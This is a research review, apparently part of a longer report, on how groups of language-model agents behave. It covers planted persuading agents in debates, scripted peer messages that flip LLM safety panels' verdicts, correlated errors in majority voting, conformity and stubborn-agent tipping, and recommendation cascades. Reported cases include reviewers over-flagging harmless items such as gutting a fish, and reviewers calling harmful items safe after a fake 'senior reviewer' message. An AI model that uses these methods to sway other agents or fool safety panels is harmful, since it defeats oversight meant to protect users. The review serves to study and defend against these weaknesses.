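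Feng and Pan tested groups of five honest and three planted agents on six benchmarks. They used six kinds of attack, three of which were absent from the training data. Against planted agents that relied on persuasion, accuracy averaged 70 percent after the first round and 90 percent after the third. Against the three strongest attacks, final accuracy was between 83 and 88 percent. The groups scored 97 to 98 percent without any attack, so the defence recovered most but not all of the lost accuracy.

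The detector classified 86 to 92 percent of agents correctly, depending on the benchmark. This is much better than the 68 to 79 percent for two earlier defences, but below the near-perfect detection claimed in the paper's abstract. It wrongly flagged 8 to 13 percent of honest agents and missed 9 to 14 percent of planted ones. In a group of this size, that means losing about one honest agent every two debates and missing about one planted agent every three debates.

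Scoring added only about 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, or 5 percent, to the running time. The total work grows with the square of the number of agents, because each protected agent scores all the others. Training also requires questions with known answers.

Each protected agent always cuts off its lowest-scoring peers, so in a group with no planted agents it will exclude honest ones. The tests always included three planted agents, so they don't show how much accuracy an honest group would lose. The training labels also depend on whether an answer was correct, so a low score doesn't show whether an agent lied or made an honest mistake. That may not matter for accuracy, but it would matter to anyone who used the score to decide which agents to trust in future.

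A designer can also take the vote before any agent reads another's message, which limits a planted agent to its one wrong vote. The table for Amayuelas's experiment measures accuracy changes from that opening vote, so it shows the effect of stopping there. The GPT-3.5 groups would have been 20 to 30 points more accurate on every task. The GPT-4o groups would have been about 6 points more accurate on two tasks and about 3 and 9 points less accurate on the other two.

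## Majority votes when every voter has read the same message

Voting before anyone has read a message isn't always possible. In many systems, the voters all first read the same text, such as a summary, a web page or the record of an earlier discussion. If that text misleads them, they may agree on a mistake even if they run different models and never see one another's answers.

### The jury theorem and its two conditions

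The case for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem, the starting point of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). The theorem assumes that a group is choosing between two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter has the same probability, above 1/2, of being right, independently of the others. Then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 1. If voters are still independent but each is right less than half the time, the majority's probability of being right falls toward 0 as the group grows.

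Voters who never communicate can still violate the independence condition if something else influences them all. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors vote to acquit. The observer should expect the eleventh to acquit too, since the evidence is probably misleading. Dietrich and List prove that as a jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the probability that its shared evidence is not misleading, because extra jurors can only correct misreadings of that evidence.

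A majority vote among language models can fail when every voter has read the same misleading evidence. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), five copies of a model separately read the same misleading selection of true posts. Across the groups of models tested, majority votes accepted 60 to 75 percent of the false or unsupported claims.

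### Higher error rates and correlated errors

Suppose each of five reviewers independently makes a mistake in 20 percent of cases. Their majority is wrong in about 6 percent. If a shared message raises every reviewer's error rate to 70 percent, the majority is wrong in 84 percent of cases, even if the errors remain independent. Voting is then less accurate than relying on a single reviewer, because each reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right.

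Correlated errors can make a majority vote no better than a single reviewer, even if each reviewer is as accurate as before. If each of the five reviewers still errs in 20 percent of cases, but they all err on the same cases, the majority is also wrong in 20 percent of cases.

A shared message can look like a higher error rate or like correlated errors, depending on which cases one counts. Suppose the message appears in 10 percent of cases and raises each reviewer's error rate from 20 to 90 percent. The reviewers' errors may be independent within the cases that have the message and within those that don't. Over all cases, though, each reviewer is wrong 27 percent of the time and the errors have a correlation of 0.22, because one reviewer's mistake makes it more likely that the message was present. A very large panel deciding by majority vote would be wrong in almost exactly the 10 percent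 of cases with the message. If the errors were independent over all cases, at the same 27 percent rate, the panel would almost never be wrong.

### A panel that flags harmless content

*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) studied panels that decide whether content is unsafe. The six reviewers were open-weight models from five families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters each. The six datasets included user prompts, chatbot replies, dialogues and descriptions of everyday actions.

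Each of the six reviewers judged an item alone, then read six lines from scripted peers and judged it again. All six peers gave the wrong label in one condition and abstained in the control condition. The reviewers never saw one another's votes, and the panel flagged an item if at least four of the six called it unsafe. One harmless item asked for the best way to gut a fish. All six reviewers called it safe when alone, and all six called it unsafe after reading that the peers had.

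A false alarm is a benign item that a reviewer or panel calls unsafe. After reading silent peers, individual reviewers raised false alarms on an average of 56.5 percent of benign items, and the panel's vote lowered the rate to 43.0 percent. After reading wrong peers, individual reviewers averaged 87.5 percent, and the vote raised the rate to 100 percent. With wrong peers, the average rate across all possible three-reviewer panels was at least 99.6 percent on each dataset.

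When the reviewers worked alone, their average false-alarm rate was 36.4 percent and the panel's was 21.6 percent. In the control condition, the average reviewer's rate rose by 20 points, even though six abstentions contain no information about an item. Hu and Qu didn't ask the reviewers to judge again without peers, so either the abstentions or the repeated question could have caused the rise. The comparison between silent and wrong peers doesn't include this initial rise.

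The experiment is also a worst case, because every benign item in the main condition came with six unanimous false claims, while a deployed panel would see such messages only some of the time. The silent peers gave no label, so the experiment can't separate the influence of the peers from that of the repeated wrong answer. In the earlier experiment by Hu and Qu, the repeated wrong answer had a large effect even without a speaker.

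### Pushes toward "unsafe" and toward "safe"

The reviewers were much readier to follow peers who called something unsafe. On three of the datasets, Hu and Qu showed them peers who contradicted the verdict they had given after the silent peers. Reviewers switched from safe to unsafe in 75.3 percent of cases and from unsafe to safe in 16.8 percent. The averages conceal large differences:

| Reviewer | Switched to "unsafe" | Switched to "safe" |
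|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.1% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 18.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.4% | 1.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% (24 cases) | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | no cases | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.5% | 17.2% |

When their peers were silent, Gemma already called all but 24 of 1,800 cases unsafe and OLMo called every one unsafe, so Gemma's count could rise only slightly and OLMo's could not rise at all.

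These differences explain why the panel missed few harmful items. It misses one only if at least three reviewers call the item safe, and only Qwen2.5-7B readily switched to "safe". Wrong peers raised the average reviewer's miss rate from 8.2 to 22.1 percent, but the panel's only from 6.3 to 7.7 percent, because the other reviewers outvoted Qwen2.5-7B.

A different message might have misled the reviewers. When a single "senior reviewer" declared a harmful item safe, Qwen2.5-7B reversed 99.4 percent of its correct verdicts and Llama reversed 75.8 percent. Gemma and Qwen2.5-32B each reversed about a third, while Mistral and OLMo reversed none. If the reviewers switched independently at these rates, at least three of the six would call a harmful item safe about 44 percent of the time.

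### Predicting the panel from its members

If each of six reviewers flags a benign item with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least four flags is

15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶.

The terms are the chances of exactly four, five and six flags, and 15 is the number of ways to choose four reviewers out of six. For p = 0.875, the average with wrong peers, the terms are 0.137, 0.385 and 0.449, which add up to about 97 percent. For p = 0.565, the average with silent peers, they are 0.289, 0.150 and 0.033, which add up to about 47 percent.

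Hu and Qu made a more exact prediction by giving each reviewer its own false-alarm rate. The table compares both predictions with the observed results.

| What the reviewers had read | Average reviewer | Panel predicted from equal rates | Panel predicted from each reviewer's rate | Panel observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from peers | 36.4% | 13.3% | 8.6% | 21.6% |
| Six silent peers | 56.5% | 47.2% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
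| Six wrong peers | 87.5% | 97.1% | 100% | 100% |

Each reviewer's own rate matters because very different panels can average 87.5 percent. One such panel has five reviewers who flag everything and a sixth who flags 25 percent. This is roughly what happened, with Qwen2.5-32B as the sixth. Such a panel always has at least five votes to flag, so its one resistant member cannot change the majority decision.

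A similar calculation works for silent peers. If two reviewers always flag, as Gemma and OLMo nearly did, the other four must each flag about 35 percent of the time for the average to be 56.5 percent. The panel needs two more votes from those four, which it gets 43 percent of the time.

The higher error rates are therefore enough to explain the panel's failure with wrong peers. But the perfect match in the last row doesn't show that the reviewers' errors were independent, because when all five reviewers flag everything, the panel does too, whether or not their errors are correlated.

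The solo votes were not independent. The panel's false-alarm rate was more than twice what the reviewers' individual rates would predict for independent votes, and the average correlation between two reviewers' errors was 0.33. Hu and Qu attribute this to shared difficulty, meaning that some benign items look unsafe to many models. One of the datasets deliberately includes such items, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program).

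### Mistakes that different models share

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes even when nobody misleads them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

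This leaves a panel with fewer independent votes than members. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The formula for the effective number of votes gave about 2.2 for the nine models, still roughly twice what Batra and colleagues found for three copies of a model after a long debate. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member was right 71.8 percent of the time, whereas independent voters with the same kinds of error would have reached about 94 percent.

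Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains only 7 to 14 percent of that shortfall. But Kohli measures difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, and an item that is easy for people may still mislead most models.

Adding more models can't remove errors of this kind. In the mathematical model of Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, each vote depends on a hidden score, part of which all the agents share. If each agent is right with probability p, above 1/2, and the scores have correlation ρ, an infinitely large majority is still wrong with probability

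Φ( −Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Li and Hai estimated ρ from 174,384 votes by 28 models on tasks such as fact checking and code review. For open-weight models from different families, it averaged about 0.6. With p = 0.8, an infinite panel would then be wrong 14 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a single agent. For repeated answers from the same model, the median correlation was about 1, so voting gained almost nothing.

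A panel whose members err more independently can still make worse decisions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 independent votes. A panel of six frontier models and five small open ones counted as 3.8. Yet the panel of three scored 93.3 percent and the mixed panel 91.5, because the small models were much less accurate. On a set of safety comparisons, where the frontier models had little advantage, the mixed panel scored 71.3 percent and the panel of three 68.0.

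A majority vote can reject a correct answer that some voters gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions. Their majority vote scored 84.3 percent, below the 90.5 percent of the best single model.

### What a mixed panel can protect against

Using different models protects a panel from mistakes that only a minority of them make, such as Qwen2.5-7B's readiness to call harmful items safe. It doesn't help when most of the models respond to a message in the same way, as five of the six did when peers called harmless items unsafe.

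A designer therefore needs models that resist misleading messages, and a model's name or release date does not reliably indicate whether it will. Hu and Qu also showed peers' wrong verdicts to four OpenAI models, using up to 40 benign items from each of three datasets. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed all its verdicts to unsafe, and GPT-4o mini changed 78 to 95 percent, depending on the dataset. GPT-4.1 mini changed only 8 to 20 percent. The newer GPT-5.4 mini changed 12 to 58 percent and was less resistant than GPT-4.1 mini on two of the three datasets.

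Open-weight models also vary widely in how often they conform. Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 of them on general academic questions. When all of a model's peers gave the same wrong answer, it abandoned between 1.8 and 83.7 percent of its right answers, depending on the model. This rate was unrelated to model size. Resistance also depends on the task. Yi-1.5-34B resisted best on both sets of multiple-choice questions but abandoned 63 percent of its right answers about obscure facts.

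The binomial formula gives a rough idea of how many resistant models a panel needs. Suppose that, after a misleading message, susceptible reviewers flag every benign item and resistant ones flag 25 percent, independently of one another. A panel of six with one or two resistant reviewers has a false-alarm rate of 100 percent. The rate is 58 percent with three, 26 percent with four, and 10 percent with five. But if the resistant reviewers all make the same mistakes, the rate is at least 25 percent however many of them the panel has. To get below that, a designer needs models that resist the message and also err on different items.

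## From one agent's response to the behaviour of a population

A panel that has read a shared message votes once. In many other systems, agents keep reading one another's answers and updating their own, so each change alters what the next agent reads. A modest tendency in how each agent responds can then determine the whole population's final answers. A theory physicists developed for magnets helps predict when this happens.

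### One agent's response curve

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured how nine models respond to the division of opinion around them. Most of their populations had 50 agents running the same model, and each agent supported one of two positions, such as globalism or nationalism. The 100 pairs of positions were mostly political, with a few harmless ones such as cats and dogs.

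At each step, a program picks one agent at random and shows it the current opinions of all the others, under random names and in random order. The agent replies with the opinion it supports, which replaces its old one. It does not see its own current opinion, any record of earlier steps, or reasons for any opinion.

If N(a) of the N agents support opinion A and N(b) support opinion B, the collective opinion is

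m = ( N(a) − N(b) ) / N.

The value of m is 1 when all agents support A, −1 when all support B, and 0 when the population is evenly split. With 35 agents for A and 15 for B, m is 0.4.

A response curve gives the probability that an agent picks an answer, depending on how many of its peers give it. For almost every model and pair of opinions, the probability of picking A closely followed

P(m) = ½ { tanh[ β(m + h) ] + 1 },

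where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures majority-following. At β = 0, the agent picks at random whatever its peers support, and at high values it nearly always joins the larger side. The number h measures the agent's bias toward A. An agent is undecided when m = −h, so with h = 0.2, opinion B needs a lead of 60 to 40 to cancel the agent's preference for A.

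### Staying at the opinion that members disfavour

Count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1. The average choice of an updating agent is then 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh[ β(m + h) ]. In a large population, m rises when this average is above m and falls when it is below. The population comes to rest where

m = tanh[ β(m + h) ].

This equation also appears in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the others and with an outside field.

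Suppose h is positive, so the agents favour A. There is always a resting point at which most agents support A. If β is above 1 and h is small, there is also one at which most support B, and between the two lies a tipping point that separates populations heading for A from those heading for B. As h grows, the resting point for B and the tipping point move closer together until they merge and disappear. At that moment, the curve tanh[ β(m + h) ] just touches the line m, so both have a slope of 1:

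β(1 − m²) = 1, which gives m = −√(1 − 1/β).

Putting this value of m back into the resting equation gives the largest bias at which a population can stay at B:

h(max) = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so h(max) is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. The table shows how an agent with β = 2 responds on either side of this limit.

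| Agents who support A | Chance that the next agent picks A, h = 0.2 | Chance that the next agent picks A, h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| 15% | 11.9% | 16.8% |
| 20% | 16.8% | 23.1% |
| 30% | 31.0% | 40.1% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 76.9% |

With h = 0.2, an agent facing an even split picks A 69 percent of the time. But when only 15 percent of agents support A, the next agent picks it 12 percent of the time, so support shrinks further. A large population that starts at m = −0.9, with 5 percent for A, rises only to about 6 percent and stays there. Support for A would have to reach about 28 percent before the agents' own preference could prevail.

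With h = 0.3, an agent facing an even split picks A 77 percent of the time, only slightly more often than before. But the chance of picking A now exceeds the share of agents already supporting A until nearly everyone does. The margin is small when support is near 15 percent, so the population still recovers, but slowly.

Chance matters more in a small population. Among 50 agents with h = 0.2, about three support A at the resting point for B, and if another 11 switched to A by chance, the population would tip back. Physicists call such states metastable because they last a long time but not forever. They last much longer in larger populations.

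### Theory and simulation

The simulations by De Marzo and colleagues behaved in this way. In one, 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, they always converged on gender self-identification. When 70 percent started with biological sex classification, some runs ended on each side, and when 90 percent did, nearly every run stayed with it. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model always returned to renewable energy. Llama 3.1 8B always returned to gender self-identification.

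A broader test used 20 pairs of opinions for each model and ran each pair ten times, starting with 95 percent of the agents on the disfavoured side. The calculated limit correctly separated the pairs where the agents stayed on that side from those where they recovered. The share of pairs in the range where agents can get stuck was over 60 percent for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and 30 percent for GPT-5 mini.

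These percentages depend on the set-up. Five wordings of the prompt all produced the same S-shaped curve, but β and h changed enough to move some pairs across the limit. The agents also had little basis for resisting their peers, because they couldn't see their own last opinion and the experimenters had turned reasoning off or down to a minimum in the models that offer it. In other experiments, each of these conditions made some models conform more.

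In the paper's title, "misalignment" means that a population supports the opposite of what its members tend to choose when the others are evenly split. Neither outcome is a failure when the choice is between cats and dogs, and people disagree about which outcome would be a failure for many of the political pairs.

### Tipping points

A population can also reach the disfavoured side because someone pushes it there. De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, and later removed them. If there are z stubborn agents for every ordinary one, all supporting B, the ordinary agents respond to a combined opinion of

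( m − z ) / ( 1 + z ).

The population tips from A to B when z is large enough to make the resting point for A disappear. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, this happens at z = 0.40, or 20 stubborn supporters of B for 50 ordinary agents. The population stays at B after the stubborn agents leave. Returning it to A takes a z of only 0.04, or about two stubborn supporters of A, because the ordinary agents are biased towards A. With no bias, tipping the population in either direction takes a z of 0.19.

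In one simulation, 35 stubborn agents permanently moved 50 Gemma agents from gender self-identification to biological sex classification. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect, because the population has no second resting point on that topic. The researchers then gradually raised and lowered the number of stubborn agents, and the populations flipped close to the predicted points. The flip happened at a different number on the way up than on the way down, so the same number of stubborn agents could coexist with either majority, depending on the population's history. The agents had no memory, so earlier pressure affected them through the population's current opinions.

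De Marzo and colleagues report that stubborn agents making up less than 10 percent of the population were enough in some cases. An attacker might need even fewer, because agents respond to the opinions they see, and a few accounts that post far more than the rest could have the effect of a much larger minority.

### Conventions and population size

Every agent in those simulations saw the whole population, but consensus can also form when agents meet only in pairs. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 agents play a naming game. In each encounter, two random agents each chose one of ten letters, gaining points if the letters matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent saw its last five encounters but wasn't told that it belonged to a population.

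Populations of three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all settled on a single letter, and all but the oldest model, Llama 2, did so by about the fifteenth round. Convergence alone isn't surprising, because the game rewards matching. More interestingly, some letters won much more often than others, even in models that showed no preference on their first move.

An agent's preference may appear only after it has a history, so a test of its first move can't detect it. In one test with the letters M and Q, an agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q picked M next in 85 percent of cases. When the letters in this history were swapped, the agent picked Q in only 45 percent of cases, whereas an unbiased agent would have picked it in 85 percent.

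After a population had settled on a letter, Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a different one. Once there were enough of these agents, the whole population adopted their letter. It took more of them to overturn a letter the model was biased towards than one it wasn't. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 percent of the group.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) is the original researchers' response to a critique arguing that such results could be due to data leakage, meaning the models had met the game and its outcomes in their training data. Memorised outcomes could explain why models converge at all, but it is harder to see how they would make different models prefer different letters.

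*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studied how the number of players changes the result. The researchers recorded four models' choice probabilities for every possible memory in a two-word game, then used these records to simulate populations too large to run directly. Playing the game could strengthen a model's initial preference, reverse it or create a new one. When the words were "her" and "his", the four models started with nearly the same tendency, but Qwen and Phi populations favoured "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations favoured "his".

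A few lucky early matches can decide which word wins in a small population, but luck averages out in a large one, so the same word wins nearly every time. For GPT-4o and one pair of words, the stronger word won 63 percent of runs in the smallest populations shown, and 72, 98 and 100 percent as the population grew. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The favoured word also changed in one case, where a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay" but populations of six or more favoured "gay".

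Population size therefore has different effects in the two kinds of experiment. In the naming game, the agents start without a history, and a larger population more reliably reaches the word that the dynamics favour. In De Marzo's simulations, a larger population that starts on the disfavoured side is less likely to escape by chance.

### Noise and mixed groups

Okawa's *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) applies a similar theory to debates in the format that Du and colleagues introduced. The main source of noise in these debates is the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The theory predicts a biased consensus when conformity is strong relative to this noise. It also predicts that the shift to biased consensus is gradual rather than sudden in the small groups typical of debate.

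The clearest tests used choices with no right answer, such as between the letters O and I, or whether Jane or John should do a set of tasks. At low temperatures, even a weak bias grew into near-unanimity within a few rounds. Groups stayed more divided at higher temperatures, and also when each agent was shown fewer of its peers.

Okawa found the same pattern in two more practical tasks. Agents debating which shares to put in a portfolio concentrated on US companies, and agents comparing chatbot replies favoured those written by their own model. Below a temperature of about 0.5, these biases became established within one or two rounds, and performance was worse. De Marzo and colleagues found that temperature hardly mattered between 0.1 and 0.5, the only range they tested. Okawa's groups also reached biased agreement in that range.

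In Okawa's equation, social pressure grows with the number of peers an agent can see, while in De Marzo's it depends on the share of peers on each side. If Okawa's equation held, β should have been about 25 times larger with 500 agents than with 20. De Marzo and colleagues found that it stayed about the same or rose slightly, so De Marzo's equation seems to describe these large groups better. The number of visible peers could still matter in small groups, where each extra opinion makes the sample less noisy.

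Mixing models weakened biased consensus. As Okawa varied the bias, groups with three copies of one model (GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek) reached average opinions between −0.7 and 0.5. Groups with one copy of each model stayed between −0.5 and 0.2, close to what the theory predicted from the single-model groups. Giving copies of one model slightly different temperatures also reduced bias and improved performance in the two practical tasks. In the share task, performance meant beating the world market, so the result partly depends on how US shares did in that period.

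### Groups that start mostly wrong

A majority can persist even when its answer is wrong. In Hu's experiments, groups of 6 to 24 agents answered multiple-choice questions, then revised their answers three times after seeing how many peers had chosen each option. On TruthfulQA, groups that started mostly right reached the right consensus in 71 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the run, compared with 0 to 32 percent for groups that started mostly wrong. The gap was similar on school science questions.

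A simple rule predicts where the outcome changes. Suppose a share p of the agents starts out right, and a fraction μ of the wrong agents all pick the same wrong option. If every agent joins the most popular answer, the right one wins when

p > μ(1 − p), or p > μ / (1 + μ).

The average μ was 0.61, which gives a threshold of 38 percent. Hu's version also adjusts for the agents' confidence and gives thresholds between 36 and 39 percent for the four models, close to where the real groups switched from wrong answers to right ones. In the chest problem, all the wrong agents agree on 560, so μ is 1 and the threshold is 50 percent. With only 40 percent of its agents right, that group would settle on the wrong total.

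If this rule is right, the revisions mostly preserve the result an initial vote would have given. Hu estimates that a filter on harmful revisions would need an AUROC of at least 0.96 to prevent nearly all wrong consensuses on the hardest questions. The agents' self-knowledge was not accurate enough to reach that level.

Increasing the number of agents from 6 to 24 made no difference. Groups that mixed models still did worse than their best members. On TruthfulQA, three mixed groups scored 60 to 66 percent, while their best members scored 71 to 77 percent alone. This is consistent with Okawa, because a mixed group can be less unanimous without being more accurate than its best member.

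### Who hears whom

Classical theories of consensus assume that each agent moves to a weighted average of the opinions it hears. Under this assumption, the pattern of connections determines how fast a population agrees. Dhayalkar (2026) tested the assumption in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, using eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model gave its credence, a probability from 0 to 1, in 45 claims that were true, false or unsettled. It then read one peer's credence and gave a new one. Repeating this with different starting points and wordings, and with no peer as a control, produced 73,080 measurements.

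If an agent's credence is x, its peer's is y and the agent's new credence is x′, the peer's effective weight is

( x′ − x ) / ( y − x ).

If an agent with a credence of 0.20 hears a peer report 0.80 and moves to 0.50, it gives the peer a weight of 0.5. If it moves to 0.10 instead, the weight is about −0.17, which can't result from averaging the two credences. When the two credences were at least 0.30 apart, 5 to 24 percent of the measured weights were negative, depending on the model. The models' credences also drifted. Two small Qwen models raised their credence in true and false claims by similar amounts, so the increase couldn't reflect evidence.

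Dhayalkar used these measurements to simulate 10,000 agents on networks of very different density. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average credence, but changing the wording of the messages often shifted it a great deal. For four of the eight models, the simulated populations usually ended up believing the false claims. Results were similar in groups of 12 real agents, where changing the network moved the final credence in false claims by at most 0.11 and changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

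The title is stronger than this evidence supports. In the large simulations, each agent heard from one random neighbour per round, however many neighbours it had, so the links never changed how much it read at once. In Okawa's sparser debates, each agent read fewer peers at once, which weakened consensus. Dhayalkar's result shows that connections matter little when agents meet one at a time and drift in a common direction.

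Stubborn agents also had less effect in these simulations. When 10 percent of the agents held a credence of 0.95, the final average moved by at most 0.15. De Marzo found a permanent shift with a much larger share of stubborn agents, and his ordinary agents saw all of them at once. Dhayalkar reports that the stubborn agents often prevented consensus, defined as a standard deviation below 0.12. But if that measure includes the stubborn agents, their own credences can push it above the threshold even when all the other agents agree. With a tenth of the population at 0.95 and everyone else at 0.50, the standard deviation is 0.135.

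### Recommendation cascades

Agents can also influence one another through a running count of earlier choices, without exchanging opinions. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted Music Lab, an experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs after seeing how often others had done so. They ran 168,480 agents on 13 models. Each agent had a short personal profile, chose four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend.

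For each model, 1,440 agents worked without seeing anyone else's choices, and their recommendations measured each song's appeal. The other agents worked in 16 separate "worlds" of 720 agents each, where all recommendation counts started at zero and each agent saw the recommendations made before it. In eight worlds, the songs appeared in random order (weak influence), and in the other eight, the most recommended came first (strong influence).

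Two measures describe the results. Let p(i) be song i's share of recommendations in one world and q(i) its share among the independent agents. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = sum over songs of p(i) × log( p(i) / q(i) ),

is zero if the two sets of shares match and grows as they move apart. Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds. Suppose two songs are equally popular among independent agents. If the first takes 80 percent in every world, divergence is 0.19 and unpredictability is zero. If it takes 80 percent in half the worlds and 20 percent in the others, divergence is the same, but nobody can tell in advance which song will win.

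Seeing the counts increased both measures in all 13 models. Average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Models without step-by-step reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as people. Reasoning models were slightly more unpredictable than people on average, but Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people under strong influence.

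Early choices had lasting effects. The table shows how closely a song's share in the influenced worlds correlated with its appeal, and how closely later agents' choices correlated with those of the first 30.

| Population | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
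| Other models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Under strong influence, the first 30 Gemma agents almost completely determined what the remaining 690 recommended, and the songs' appeal hardly mattered.

Hashemi and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each world. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, the later downloads matched the songs' appeal more closely. Under weak influence, the average correlation between downloads and appeal rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Among the models, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, with an average change near zero under strong influence. For Gemma 3 4B, this means an early mistake lasted. The lack of improvement is less worrying for GPT-5, because its recommendations stayed close to the songs' appeal and there was less to correct.

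In Hashemi's experiment, more capable models were less susceptible. Under strong influence, a model's score on a general index of ability had a rank correlation of −0.85 with divergence and −0.73 with unpredictability. De Marzo and colleagues found instead that larger models usually followed the majority more closely. The tasks may explain the difference. Hashemi's agents could read the lyrics, and some could reason about them, while De Marzo's agents saw little except other agents' opinions. A model that reads such a prompt better may simply track the majority more accurately. The higher-scoring models in Hashemi's experiment were also mostly the reasoning models, so the correlations can't separate general ability from reasoning.

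The comparison with people is only rough. The Music Lab participants listened to different songs, chose how many to try and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. Under weak influence, they also saw a grid rather than a list. Divergence gives extra weight to songs that become hits despite having little initial appeal. The models' independent choices were already more unequal than people's, so more songs probably had almost no support, which could inflate the models' divergence figures.

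However, people working alone strongly preferred songs near the top of the list, while most models chose almost evenly from all positions. In the strong-influence condition, the popular songs were at the top, so some of the human herding may only reflect where people looked. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that the comparison needs a new experiment in which people do exactly the same task as the agents.

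## Whether tests of single agents predict what groups do

Testing one agent takes far less computing than running a population. Solo tests, user-pressure tests and scripted-peer tests would therefore save developers work if their results also predicted how live agents running the same model behave together.

### Solo answers and group answers

*MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025) compared the moral judgements of solo agents with those of groups. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated 90 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some statements were about harming a few people to help many, and others were about making sacrifices for strangers. Groups of six agents discussed each statement for four rounds. The researchers also ran a version with the statements and scale reversed.

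The solo agents got the same prompt as the others, which told them they belonged to a group. The first agent to speak in each group gave much the same ratings as a solo agent. Later differences therefore arose during the discussion, although some may have come from rating the same statement four times.

When all six agents ran the same model, group ratings clearly differed from solo ratings in six of twelve comparisons, and a seventh was borderline. Most of the differences were tiny, with an effect size (where 0 means no difference) of 0.12 or less in eleven comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on the reversed statements, at 0.32. Groups with one agent from each model differed more from the average of the solo ratings, with an effect size of 0.42 on the statements about harm. Some groups also moved toward the ends of the rating scale. Erisken and colleagues conclude that solo preferences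 don't generally predict group preferences.

Their statistical test can't establish this. It asks whether the ratings in one set tend to be higher than those in another, which is a different question from whether one set predicts the other. Suppose a solo agent and two groups rate four statements:

| Statement | Solo agent | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 2 |
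| C | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 3 |

Group 1 always rates one point higher than the solo agent. With enough data the test would detect this difference, even though the solo ratings predict Group 1's perfectly. Group 2 gives the same four ratings as the solo agent in a different order, so the test would find no difference, but the correlation between Group 2's ratings and the solo ratings is zero.

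The test also uses thousands of ratings, so it detects differences too small to matter. And it treats the ratings of six agents who have just agreed with one another as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A better analysis would compare the average solo rating with the average group rating for each of the 90 statements.

The agents' stated reasons also didn't reliably predict how much their ratings changed. Another language model classified these reasons and attributed convergence to peer pressure in 63 percent of the relevant Claude responses and 0.2 percent of the Gemini ones. But Claude's group ratings hardly differed from its solo ratings, while Gemini's differed somewhat more.

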